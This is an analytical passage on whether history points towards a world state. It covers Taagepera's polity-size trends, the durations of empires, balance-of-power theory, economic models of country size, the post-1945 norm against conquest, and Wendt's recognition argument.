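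The forecast dates vary too widely for any single one to deserve much confidence, though this does not cast doubt on the past trend. The spread may also understate the uncertainty, because every forecaster assumed the trend would continue. Naroll assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up twenty-four years later.

The later forecasts agree that a world state is far off. Taagepera and Nemčok consider one highly unlikely much before AD 3000 "if the past offers any guidance whatsoever". The long-term trend is much too slow to produce one this century, so anyone who expects one by then needs to point to some new cause.

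### Why the lines may not reach one

Population matters more than area, since a world state would have to govern people and much of the Earth's land is nearly empty. But the population line fits worse than the area line. The effective number of polities by population fell from about a thousand in 3000 BC to about 5 around AD 100, and Taagepera describes it as essentially stationary since then. It returned to about 5 in the nineteenth century and then rose to 15 between 1900 and 1995. The fitted line falls from 29 to 6 over the nineteen centuries since AD 100, so the r² of 0.68 mostly reflects the first three thousand years. A line fitted only to the period since AD 100 would give no date for a world state.

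Part of the recent rise in the effective number came from faster population growth outside China, not from states splitting up. China's share of the world's people fell from 37 per cent in 1800 to 21 per cent in 1995. That fall alone raised the maximum possible effective number from 7.3 (1 ÷ 0.37²) to almost 23, however small the other states are. The population measure therefore reflects differences in birth and death rates as well as political change.

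The area line has a different weakness, which Taagepera pointed out in a footnote. Empires often reached record sizes by taking land where few people lived. The Mongols held vast stretches of steppe, Russia the far north, and Britain the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have now divided up all such land except Antarctica, so any new record will require conquest or merger. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, in a review of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, objects that they do not discuss the norm against conquest since 1945. He thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions.

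Taagepera argued in 1997 that splits would not undo much of the trend. Even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet regained its independence, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India, the effective number of polities by area would stay below 30. To make the world as fragmented as it was in 1500, the United States, Brazil, Australia and the core areas of Russia, China and Canada would all have to break into several pieces. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the world will return to thousands of small polities. But the effective number has stayed between 9 and 30 for two centuries, and it could equally well remain in that range as fall to one.

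The data cannot rule out a decline that levels off before reaching a single polity, because nobody has derived the curve from a mechanism. Taagepera says this remains to be done, and he calls extrapolations highly speculative until then. Suppose the effective number of polities by area is falling towards ten instead of one, so that every value on his line should be ten higher. His line gives 75 for 1500 and 29 for 1995, while the altered line gives 85 and 39. The figures scatter far too widely to tell these curves apart, yet his reaches a single polity around 3800 and the other never does. Knowing why polities merge might make it possible to choose between them, but a better fit to the same maps would not be enough.

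Taagepera also treats all land outside Antarctica as one political system for the whole five thousand years, although the Americas and Australia seem to have been cut off from Eurasia for most of that time. He argues that the line would fit poorly if this assumption were badly wrong, so a good fit vindicates it. But the line could fit well even if the assumption were badly wrong. If four isolated continents of equal size each slowly united under its own government, the effective number for the whole world would fall for thousands of years and might fit a trend line very well. It would then stop at four, because no government could reach another continent.

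European ships eventually connected the continents, and European empires then took over much of the Americas, Africa and Australia. This helped push the effective number to its lowest point, but first contact between the continents can't happen again. *Power and Size* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue, 2017) instead studies five systems of states separately, from 2700 BC on.

The slope of the line, and therefore the forecast date, is also much less certain than the r² of 0.90 suggests. A polity's size in one decade depends mostly on its size in the decade before, so a hundred readings from an atlas carry much less information than a hundred independent measurements. A series in which each figure is the previous one plus a random change often follows a straight line closely, even with no underlying trend. Random changes are, however, an unlikely explanation for a fall from hundreds of thousands to 24.

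Some of the figures are doubtful too. Taagepera thought that the effective number of polities before the first states might have been anywhere from 100,000 to over a million. A line drawn from 100,000 in 3200 BC to the 1995 value reaches one about 430 years later than a line drawn from a million. Figures for better-documented periods can also be uncertain. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, discusses the Medes of ancient Iran, who historians in the 1970s believed ruled from the river Halys in Anatolia to central Iran or even Afghanistan. Firm evidence of their rule covers only an area in the Zagros Mountains around Ekbatana, though they could also bully their neighbours.

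Even perfect maps would record only formal independence. Taagepera counted the Soviet Union's satellites in Eastern Europe as separate polities because they remained distinct members of the international community. By the same rule, a world federation of the kind Wendt describes might leave the effective number of polities at 24, if maps still showed its members as separate states. The extrapolations forecast one territorial state that has absorbed all the others, so they could miss both a looser world state and a singleton that left national governments in place.

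### Sudden jumps in size

The effective number fell unevenly. Taagepera identified three periods in which polities suddenly became much larger, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He found no evidence of a polity larger than about 10,000 square kilometres much before 3000 BC. The kingdoms of Upper and Lower Egypt then reached about ten times that size, and after they united, Egypt covered 250,000 square kilometres.

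Before 650 BC, the effective number of polities by area never fell below 8,000, and after 500 BC it never rose above 1,300. Taagepera attributes this drop to better ways of governing at a distance. Persian kings gave provincial governors considerable power but kept them from becoming independent princes, partly by using relay stations to speed up messages. A few centuries later, China divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another.

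The third jump began between 1600 and 1800. The compass opened the oceans to travel, and the telegraph later helped governments hold distant territories together. The effective number by area has stayed below 30 since 1800. It fell to its lowest value, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land. Taagepera was not certain that this was a separate jump, because the Mongol Empire had briefly brought the number down to 30 five centuries earlier. The population figures show no jump at this time.

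Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People and Yet Fewer States*, explain all three phases by breakthroughs in the speed of messages, and call the resulting states Runner, Rider and Engineer empires. If they are right, a fourth jump would need a different cause, because a message can already cross the world in a fraction of a second and making it faster would hardly help anyone govern.

In *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues treat such jumps as exceptions to a cycle. In most periods, the largest polity in a region grows and declines, and then it or a rival grows to about the same size. Occasionally the largest polity becomes about twice as large as any before it. Chase-Dunn and colleagues call this change an upsweep if later polities stay near the new level, and a surge if sizes fall back. They also distinguish an ordinary decline from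 a collapse, in which sizes drop well below their usual low point.

They trace one network of allied and warring states that began in Mesopotamia, merged with Egypt's around 1500 BC and eventually took in the whole world. They find five upsweeps in it: Akkadian-Egyptian, West Asian-Mediterranean, Islamic, Mongol and modern. The Mongol case does not fit their definition well, because the empire broke up after about a century and no polity matched its size until the British Empire did in the nineteenth century. They class Baghdad's sudden growth in the tenth century as a surge because no other city equalled it for a thousand years, and the Mongol empire looks like a surge for the same reason.

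A later working paper, *Comparing World-Systems*, lists twenty-two upsweeps and nineteen large declines in polity size across several regions, along with fifty-nine smaller upswings and fifty-eight downswings. It attributes the long-term growth of polities to the large changes. Upsweeps outnumber large declines by only three, so this growth depends on that small surplus, or on the increases having been bigger than the declines.

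Chase-Dunn and colleagues argue that in most upsweeps, a state on the edge of an older group of states conquered the whole group, as the Assyrians, Persians and Romans did. One explanation they consider is that such a state does not have to defend its rear and can concentrate its army on one front. In modern times, they argue, the leading powers have instead been trading states, first the Dutch, then Britain and the United States. These states fought challengers such as Napoleonic France and Germany to prevent any single empire from ruling the richest countries. Chase-Dunn and colleagues believe that humanity will need a world state, but see "nothing inevitable" about one forming, especially in the next several decades.

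If growth comes in jumps, the date of a world state depends on when the next jump comes and how large it is. Taagepera's three jumps were about 2,400 and 2,200 years apart. Two intervals are too few to establish a regular pattern, and each jump had its own causes.

### Larger polities have not lasted longer

Taagepera measured how long a polity lasted by counting the years it spent above half of its stable maximum size. The median for seventy-eight large polities that had run their full course was 130 years, with no tendency to rise or fall over five millennia. Only sixteen lasted 300 years or more. Among the longest-lived were the Parthian and Sassanid empires in Iran, which he counted as one polity lasting 700 years, and the Tufan empire in Tibet, which lasted 580. A chapter of the 2024 book, *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, gives about 180 years for the largest empires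 and 100 years when lesser but still major states are included, and also reports no increase in duration over time.

Polities that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer. Taagepera's average relation is *D* = 25√*R*, where *D* is the duration and *R* is the number of years the polity took to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its maximum size. Russia took 235 years, the longest he found, so the formula gives it a duration of about 385 years, from 1665 to 2050. The correlation is weak, and half of all large polities last longer than the formula predicts.

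The forecasts give only the date when one polity would first rule the whole world. A world state no more durable than past empires would lose half its territory within a century or two, and the effective number of polities would rise again.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose that decline follows from growing administrative costs. They fitted one equation to the territories of fourteen empires, most of them from Taagepera's data. If *x* is an empire's territory and *t* is the time since its peak, the territory changes at the rate

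*rx*(1 − e^(*αt*))

where *r* and *α* are positive numbers that differ between empires. Before the peak *t* is negative, the bracket is positive and the empire grows. After the peak the bracket is negative and the empire shrinks by a larger percentage each year. The authors interpret the exponential term as the burden of administering the empire. As evidence, they note that Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. This is roughly 5 to 7 per cent a year, close to the *α* of 7 per cent that they fitted for Britain.

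This equation would rule out a permanent world state if it held for every polity, but it assumes eventual decline, because the burden in it grows with time alone, whatever the size of the empire. All fourteen empires in the sample had also already declined, so the sample could not have revealed a stable one. The authors smoothed out some abrupt losses as probable artefacts of how the areas were recorded. One of these was Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did become independent in 1822. The same equation fits Nazi Germany, which fell because other states defeated it. The curve matches many rises and falls, but the fit does not show that administrative costs caused them.

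The durations of past polities may be a poor guide to how long a world state would last. Outside enemies destroyed many large polities, such as the Jurchen empire in northern China, which fell to the Mongols, and a world state would have no outside enemies. It could still break up from within. Spain lost most of its empire when Latin America became independent, and Britain lost most of its own when its dominions and colonies did.

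## Why states stop growing and why their number has risen since 1945

The number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945, although polities had been growing larger for five thousand years. States stop growing partly because rivals can ally against the strongest one and because large states contain people who want different governments. Nationalists have also broken up empires, and most governments now refuse to recognise conquests. Some writers reply that unification has continued through international organisations.

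### Alliances against the strongest state

Political scientists call it balancing when weaker states ally against the strongest one to keep it from dominating them. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern advocate of balance-of-power theory, wrote in 1993 that hegemony, the dominance of one state, leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". If he was right, conquest could never produce a world state, because any state that came close would provoke an alliance strong enough to stop it.

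Such alliances are hard to keep together. Suppose one state has 40 units of military strength and three others have 20 each. The three together outweigh the strongest by 60 to 40, but fighting takes lives and money, so each would rather leave it to the other two. If one stays out, the sides are equal. If the strongest state then defeats one of its opponents and takes over its strength, it has 60 units against 40, and the two remaining states are too weak even if they unite. A single failure to unite may therefore be enough for the strongest state to conquer the rest, provided it can govern what it takes.

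Seven large states competed in China in the third century BC, and Qin was the strongest. The other six allied against it several times, but Qin broke up their alliances with bribes and separate peace offers. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered them one after another. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while Qin took the rest. Hui (2007) studies this system in *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System*.

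European alliances failed repeatedly too. France defeated or outlasted five coalitions between 1792 and 1809 before a sixth took Paris in 1814. Britain could keep organising new ones because the sea protected it and its trade paid for subsidies to its allies. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue, 2010) attributes the absence of an empire uniting Europe largely to this kind of trade, since states that lived by it had less reason to seize their neighbours' land. In East Asia, one state repeatedly came to dominate the others until Europeans drew the region into their own system in the nineteenth century.

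Researchers have since tested Waltz's claim on other regions and periods. Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth edited *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) to challenge it, with chapters on ancient Greece, Rome, India and China, the Americas and East Asia. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), a joint article by many of the contributors, grants that balancing has mattered at times but denies that it is a law of history. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) summarises a review of four books on the theory, which concluded that the evidence contradicts its stronger versions. According to *The Foundations of Political Realism*, one reason is that the theory rests mainly on modern European history, which is atypical.

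Wilkinson's count of past civilisations fits this verdict, since empires that had conquered every major rival were common but not the rule. Balancing therefore does not reliably prevent a world state. The limited size of today's states may be a better obstacle for now. Chase-Dunn and Inoue observe that each leading trading power, from the Dutch to the United States, was larger relative to the whole system than the one before, but they see no single state today large enough to continue the series.

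### What simulated conquest produces

In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman and two colleagues simulated 10, 50 or 100 states fighting over a square grid. They varied the size of the grid, whether it had edges, how decisive each conflict was, and how much the states differed in confidence. They ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times, for a total of 8,100 runs. A run stopped when only one state remained or when no state had fought for 50 steps. Most runs ended with one state. The overconfident states usually won, as long as war used up fairly few resources.

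This supports Carneiro's view that repeated conquest tends towards a single polity. But because each run stopped once one state had won, the simulation could not show whether that state would have lasted. Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin's *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* simulated Carneiro's theory with villages that could secede as well as conquer. The simulated polities grew and broke up in continual cycles. A third simulation, Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022), modelled Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Large states there conquered one another and occasionally collapsed, and Bennett could match the historical record only by adding advances in warfare and farming at particular times and places. Conquest produces a lasting single state only if the conquered cannot secede, so a forecast also needs a theory of why they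 secede.

### Shared costs and different preferences

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore proposed a theory of what limits the size of states. A large country can spread the cost of its courts, currency and army over many taxpayers. But it also contains more people who disagree about language, law and policy and must live under one government. The best size for a country balances the savings against the disagreement.

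Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, added trade to the model. They place the world's people evenly along a line of length 1, where the distance between two people represents how differently they want to be governed. A country is a segment of length *S* with its government in the middle, so its citizens live *S*/4 from their government on average. Running a government costs a fixed amount *G*, and each unit of distance costs a citizen *h*. Openness to trade, *ω*, runs from 0 for closed borders to 1 for free trade, and *Z* is a person's income under free trade. The average citizen's welfare is

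*W* = *Z*[*ω* + (1 − *ω*)*S*] − *G*/*S* − *hS*/4

The first term is income, which depends on the country's size only if borders hinder trade. The second is each citizen's share of the cost of government, and the third is the average cost of disagreement. Welfare is highest where a small change in *S* makes no difference to it, which is where (1 − *ω*)*Z* + *G*/*S*² − *h*/4 = 0. The best size is therefore

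*S** = √(4*G* ÷ (*h* − 4(1 − *ω*)*Z*))

and the best number of countries is 1/*S**.

Suppose that *G* is 0.01, *h* is 4 and *Z* is 1.5. The table compares free trade with half-open borders (*ω* = 0.5).

| Number of countries | Tax per person | Cost of disagreement | Welfare under free trade | Welfare with half-open borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
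| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Under free trade, ten countries are best. With half-open borders the best number is five, because people in a small country lose more income when they cannot trade freely with their neighbours. If borders were completely closed, welfare would keep rising with size, and one world state would be best. Under free trade, one state would be better than two only if *h* fell below 0.08, a fiftieth of the value assumed here.

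This model predicts that a global economy will lead to more and smaller states, rather than to the global government many people expect. If borders are open, a company in a small country can sell to the whole world, so its owners and workers do not need a large home market. A region that dislikes its national government can then leave at little economic cost. In data from many countries, Alesina and colleagues find that a country's size matters less for growth when its economy is more open to trade.

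### Who decides the borders

Nobody sets borders to maximise the world's welfare. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) compares the borders that would be best with those that voters, rulers and armies would choose. Spolaore imagines three equally large regions, North, Centre and South, which can share one government or have one each. If the fixed cost of government is 3 per person in a separate region, it is 1 in a union, so everyone saves 2. A majority in the union would choose a government that suits the Centre, because it is the compromise between the other two. Suppose living under that government is as bad for each northerner and southerner as losing 2.5. This is more than they save, so two thirds of the voters would break up the union. They would do so even though the union is better overall, since it saves 6 for every three people, one from each region, and the northerner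 and southerner together lose only 5.

The Centre could prevent the break-up by paying the other two regions to stay, but once they had agreed, it could stop paying. Spolaore describes how Italy and Austria dealt with a similar problem in 1971 through a treaty that promised autonomy to the German-speaking Italian province of Bozen/Bolzano and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. A world state could not offer its regions such a guarantee, because there would be no foreign government to sign the treaty and no court outside its control.

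If the Centre fights to keep the union, the outcome depends on how much each side is willing to spend. Let *r* be the cost of disagreement divided by the fixed cost of government per person in a separate region. When *r* is above 2/3, Spolaore's model gives the rebels a probability of success of (*r* − 2/3) ÷ (*r* − 1/3). In the example *r* is 2.5/3, so the rebels would win one time in three.

Rulers who do not depend on voters prefer larger states, because they can tax more people while ignoring many of their complaints. In Alesina and colleagues' version of the model, a ruler has to keep only a fraction of the population reasonably content. With the numbers in the table and free trade, rulers who needed the support of one eighth of their subjects would divide the world into five countries, although ten would be best for the people. As rulers come to need wider support, they prefer smaller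 states. Cederman and Gleditsch (2004), in *Conquest and Regime Change*, describe how democracy spread from a handful of states to about half of them.

Fear of war also favours size, because a larger population can share the cost of defence. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, derive the number of countries that would result if a majority in every affected country had to approve any change of borders:

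*N* = √((*g* − *pe*) ÷ 2*K*)

Here *g* is the cost of disagreement and *K* the fixed cost of government, the *h* and *G* of the earlier formula. The probability that a meeting between foreigners leads to conflict is *p*, and *e* measures what is at stake. With *g* at 4, *K* at 0.01 and no conflict, *N* is about 14, more than the ten countries that would be best for everyone together. If conflict is certain and *e* is 3, *N* falls to 7. Alesina and Spolaore offered this link between less conflict and more countries as a reason why several countries broke up when the Cold War ended. It would also make a world state harder to hold together, because its citizens would have no foreign enemy to unite them.

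Elites can block a union even when it would make their countries richer. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) gives an example in which unification raises output by about 45 per cent, but the leaders of both blocs gain more from staying apart. The example shows only that this is possible, because the result follows from the numbers it assumes. Each leader's private benefits from division include items worth 7 and 6, in an economy that produces 3.42 in total.

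### Why the number of states first fell and then rose

Alesina and Spolaore's account, in which trade makes small states viable and so should increase the number of states, does not fit the nineteenth century. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, point out that international trade grew from about 2 per cent of world output in 1820 to 8 per cent a century later, while the number of states fell from 125 to 54 on the eve of the First World War. After 1945 both rose, with trade passing 20 per cent of output by 2010 and the number of states passing 190.

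Gancia and colleagues explain the reversal by separating two tasks of government, regulating markets and providing services such as schools. Differing regulations make trade across a border costly, and this cost matters more as transport gets cheaper and people have more to trade. At first the most efficient remedy is a larger country, with one government doing both tasks, and great powers may conquer territory to get access to its markets. Once trade is important enough, two levels of government become more efficient. An international union regulates the market, and many small countries run their own schools and welfare systems.

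They test this on data since 1870. Growing trade was associated with territorial expansion before international unions existed and with contraction afterwards, and countries that belonged to unions tended to lose territory. These are correlations, and the colonial empires ended as unions spread, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in the data.

*Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era* (Bonfatti and Coşar, 2022) explains the same fall and rise without international unions. When Britain and a few other countries had industry and the rest of the world farmed, empires were valuable because they made it cheaper to exchange manufactured goods for crops. As industry spread, industrial countries traded more with each other, and colonies became less useful. Both theories fit the curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell which is right. In either theory, though, conquest became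 unprofitable for economic reasons that could last.

Those reasons depend on open trade. In *Globalization and Political Geography*, Etro (2003) finds that a world of large protectionist states and a world of smaller open states could each be stable, but that people would be better off in the second. The United States raised its tariffs steeply in 2025. These models imply that if other large economies closed their markets for decades, small states would have more reason to merge and large ones more reason to expand.

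### Counting states since 1945

United Nations membership overstates the increase in the number of states. It has risen by 142, from 51 founding members to 193, but some countries that were already independent in 1945 joined much later, such as Switzerland in 2002. Alesina and colleagues count 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002. The 2002 figure includes the 191 UN members at the time, the Vatican and Taiwan. Montenegro and South Sudan have since become independent, so the same method gives 195 countries today, an increase of 119 since 1946. Including Kosovo and Palestine, which many governments recognise but which are not UN members, would bring the total to 197.

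Most of the new states came from the end of the European colonial empires. Seventeen countries joined the UN in 1960, sixteen of them African. A smaller group followed the collapse of communist rule, when the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up. The UN has admitted no new members since South Sudan became independent in 2011. Hardly any colonies remain, so the main source of new states has run out. The increase since 1945 is therefore poor evidence that the number will keep rising, just as the earlier merging of villages described by Carneiro is poor evidence that it will fall to one.

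Trade and democracy made independence easier, but they do not explain which groups wanted it. Nationalists hold that each people should have its own state, so a government that rules several peoples loses authority as this idea spreads. Cederman suggested that the change was fairly peaceful where a state had assimilated its outlying regions before nationalism arrived. Elsewhere, the borders of states cut across those of nations, and people fought to secede, to unite with others of their nation or to recover territory. Preliminary runs of his simulation supported this. Nationalism has also united states, as in nineteenth-century Germany and Italy, but always by marking off one nation from others. Wendt nevertheless treats the break-up of empires as a step towards a world state.

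Demands for independence have outlasted the colonial empires. Spolaore cites a survey from 2000 that found secessionist movements in at least 52 countries. Alesina and Spolaore wrote in *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* (E-International Relations, 2015) that they expected such demands to stay strong as long as the world remained democratic, peaceful and open. They thought China might break up, as the Soviet Union did, if communist rule ended there. That would change how the world's people are divided among countries far more than the independence of another dozen small countries.

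### The norm against conquest

For most of history, a ruler who won territory in war could expect others to accept the result. After 1945, governments came to treat existing borders as protected, and Gleditsch objected to Taagepera and Nemčok's extrapolation for this reason. He observes that no large state has grown substantially since then, apart from a few mergers. These include Tanganyika with Zanzibar in 1964 and the two Germanies and the two Yemens in 1990, but none created a state large enough to affect the long-term trend.

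The objection is serious because conquest produced so much of the trend. If conquest has stopped, the forecasts hold only if another process unites states equally fast, and voluntary mergers have been far too rare. Taagepera and Nemčok could answer that eighty years is a short time in a record of five thousand years, and that empires have paused for longer before growing again. This reply is fair only if the current pause is temporary, and we cannot tell that from the trend.

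The norm against conquest has never stopped all conquest. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Indonesia held East Timor for twenty-four years. Governments have sometimes enforced the norm. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of more than thirty countries drove it out within seven months. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most serious challenge so far. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022. The UN General Assembly declared the second annexation invalid by 143 votes to 5, but Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine in 2025.

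The United States, which led the coalition that freed Kuwait, has also become a less certain defender of the norm. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland or the Panama Canal. A year later he said he would not use force over Greenland, though he still wanted the United States to own it.

A weaker norm against conquest would remove one obstacle to larger states, but the immediate effect on their size is tiny. Russia has fought for years to take about 120,000 square kilometres, a fifth of Ukraine, which adds 0.7 per cent to its territory. If conquest is rare mainly because it is expensive and brings little that trade cannot, it could remain rare even if governments stopped condemning it. If the norm has been the main restraint, its collapse could restart the growth of large states. These explanations are hard to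 separate using evidence from the period since 1945, because the norm, nuclear weapons and open trade all arrived within a few years of each other.

### Whether unification has changed form

Counts of states would miss unification if governments stayed formally independent but handed their powers to common institutions. Graber suggests that this kind of voluntary federation may be the final form of political evolution. His regression of federation on population density uses eleven data points and has an R² of 0.75, and the probability of so strong a relationship arising by chance is supposedly below one in a thousand.

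That probability assumes that the observations are independent, but each decade's density depends mostly on the previous decade's. The date alone also predicts federation about as well as density does. Suppose the world scores 0 for 1900 and 1910, 1 for the three decades from 1920, when the League of Nations existed, and 2 from 1950 to 2000, under the United Nations. A regression of this crude score on the date alone has an R² of 0.80. The number of cars or university graduates would probably also predict the score well, even though neither caused the UN to be created.

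A better test would be whether federation advanced most in the decades when density rose fastest, or in the most crowded regions. It would have to account for the timing of the League and the UN, which both followed world wars. That timing suggests that the wars mattered more than gradual crowding.

International organisations have some powers that once belonged only to states. Chase-Dunn and Inoue call the UN and the international financial institutions a "proto-state" rather than a state because UN members can go to war with each other and remain members, whereas provinces of a federation may not fight each other. The UN Security Council can authorise force on behalf of all UN members, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

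The European Union has gone further. Its members share a market, a court and, in most cases, a currency. It is less clear whether this is a step towards a single state. Gancia and colleagues theorise that a union removes the need for larger countries, so it could eventually cover the world and leave more states than before. Alesina and Spolaore likewise argue that the EU makes secession more attractive, since a region such as Catalonia would need the Spanish government less if the EU already did much of that government's work.

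Giving the members of a federation more autonomy does not necessarily keep it together either. Spolaore's work suggests that decentralisation reduces the incentive to secede only in states that are already highly decentralised, and may increase it in centralised ones. Some scholars believe that federal structures made it easier for Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union to break up. A loose world federation, which many governments would find easier to join than a centralised one, could have the same weakness.

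Governments have recently both joined and left international bodies. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. In 2025 Timor-Leste joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on pandemics. But Britain left the European Union in 2020, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, and the United States left the World Health Organization a year later.

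None of the new members gave up control of its armed forces, so comparing the number of entries and exits would be a poor measure of progress towards a world state. Even under NATO's treaty, each government decides how to respond when another member is attacked. The exits are more informative because they show how much authority the members had kept. When eleven southern states tried to leave the United States in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a war to stop them. The European Union's other members negotiated terms with Britain after it voted to leave, and let it go.

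## Wendt's argument from the struggle for recognition

States have kept the right to leave the unions they join, so anyone who predicts a world state has to explain why they would give up that right. Wendt argues that people want recognition, and that in the long run they can all have it only in a world state. He does not think fear of war alone is enough, because states that can destroy each other may deter each other indefinitely, and each may distrust the others too much to disarm first.

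### What people want besides safety

To recognise someone, in Wendt's sense, is to accept limits on how you may treat them and to owe them reasons if you overstep those limits. Slaves and enemies in a war without rules have no such standing, so others may kill them as they see fit. People want recognition partly for safety, but Wendt, following Hegel, thinks they also need it to be anyone in particular. Nobody can be a teacher without students who treat them as one, or a citizen without fellow citizens. He ranks the desire for recognition equally with the desire for security. Soldiers and revolutionaries often risk their lives for recognition, but many oppressed people do not.

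Thin recognition is equal standing under the law as an independent subject with rights. Thick recognition is esteem for what makes a person or group special, such as virtue, success, being a great power or being God's chosen people. A law can give equal standing to everyone at once, so a struggle for it can end. The struggle for esteem never ends, because people can always find new things to be esteemed for. But Wendt's argument requires only that they pursue esteem without violence and under the authority of a state, as rival churches and football clubs do in most countries.

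People seek recognition both as individuals and as members of groups. A foreign army may kill someone just for belonging to the wrong state, so nobody's standing is secure until other groups recognise their group. Wendt concludes that states seek recognition too, on behalf of their members. For simplicity, he leaves aside struggles within states and conflicts over wealth. He thinks economic conflict may delay a world state but is not a compelling reason for states to keep their sovereignty forever. In *Recognition, multiplicity and the elusive international*, Hoseason (2021) criticises recognition theory in general for failing to connect different areas of international politics. The criticism applies here, because citizens of a rich country have an economic reason to keep control of its borders, however fully they recognise foreigners as people.

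Wendt argues that recognition leads to political union by changing how people see themselves. When two actors recognise each other, each becomes part of the other's identity, and they begin to think of themselves as "we", at least with respect to the status they have granted each other. His example is 1648, when European states recognised each other's sovereignty. This confirmed them as separate states but also made them members of one society, whose rules they would defend together against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire.

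Greenhill (2008), in *Recognition and Collective Identity Formation in International Politics*, checked this step against research in psychology. He found support for the claim that people need recognition from others to have a sense of self. But much of the experimental work on groups does not support the claim that recognition creates a common identity. In the best-known experiments, published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted Bristol schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys then divided money among the others. They favoured their own group, and often gave up a larger sum for it to widen its lead over the other group, although nobody had denied the other group's standing.

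A short experiment with schoolboys cannot show what centuries of contact do to states. But Wendt needs some mechanism by which recognition widens loyalties, and Greenhill concludes that without one the theory does not predict fundamental change in the international system. The example of 1648 does not help much, because the states that recognised each other then went on fighting each other for three centuries. Wendt also illustrates their solidarity by their willingness to act against an outsider, and a world state would have no outsiders.

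### Why one-sided recognition should fail

An actor might prefer to receive recognition without giving it, since giving it means accepting limits. Wendt argues that one-sided recognition eventually fails for two reasons. People who lack recognition obey half-heartedly, so their rulers have to rely on force, which is hard to sustain once people resist. Recognition given under duress is also worth little to the person who receives it. In Hegel's story of the master and the slave, the master wants someone to acknowledge him as a free person, but only the slave does so, and the master regards the slave as a thing. He can get recognition worth having only from a person he recognises in turn.

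The story has only two characters, which makes the master's position look weaker than it usually was. A Roman slaveholder did not need his slaves' esteem to feel worthy, because he had the esteem of other slaveholders. States can also seek recognition from their peers. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019) discusses a book on status and war by the political scientist Jonathan Renshon. Barnhart concludes from the book that when Germany sought status before the First World War, it aimed almost exclusively to impress Britain and France. Levy argues that Japan went to war with China in 1894 mainly to win acceptance as a great power. Neither Germany nor Japan needed the esteem of the people in its colonies. If masters can recognise each other, their rule may still fail because repression is expensive, but not because they lack recognition.

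Wendt concedes that unequal orders have long survived. He suggests that their subjects may have put safety first, learned to think they deserved no better, or been unable to organise a revolt against armed rulers. These explanations are plausible, but he does not show that people must eventually overcome these obstacles. The same obstacles could also preserve inequality between states as well as within them. He also holds that people can need recognition without knowing it. This makes the theory harder to test, because a population that never rebels would not count as evidence against it.

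Some historical evidence supports Wendt's argument. Slavery was legal for thousands of years, but every country has now abolished it, most recently Mauritania in 1981. Most colonies have become independent. However, inequality between states can take milder forms, which lower-ranking states may have reasons to accept. *Status preservation vis-à-vis hegemonic misrecognition* (2026) argues that recognition by a dominant state helps stabilise its allies' standing in the international hierarchy. An ally that values this standing would lose it if the hierarchy disappeared.

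### From enemies to allies

Wendt applies this reasoning to states in five stages, which he treats as a series of logical problems rather than a timetable. The world may skip a stage or fall back, but he expects two steps forward for every step back.

In the earliest stage, a system of states, states don't recognise each other and regard each other as enemies without rights. A much stronger state may conquer its neighbour, and continued conquests could eventually leave one state ruling the world. Wendt thinks this empire would break up unless the conqueror recognised its new subjects as full members, in which case a stable world state would have arrived early. Two equally strong states can't conquer each other, so both keep paying for armies until they wear each other out and agree to recognise each other. Exhaustion doesn't always lead to recognition. North and South Korea stopped fighting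 in 1953 but have still not signed a peace treaty.

In a society of states, governments recognise each other's sovereignty but not each other's citizens. They no longer try to eliminate each other, but they still fight limited wars over territory and other gains. These wars become more expensive as weapons improve, and they kill people whose state is not in danger. Wendt thinks people have good reason to risk death for a state whose existence is at stake, because their standing depends on it, but much less reason to do so for a province. He expects them to press their leaders to give up war altogether, but leaves open whether this requires democracy.

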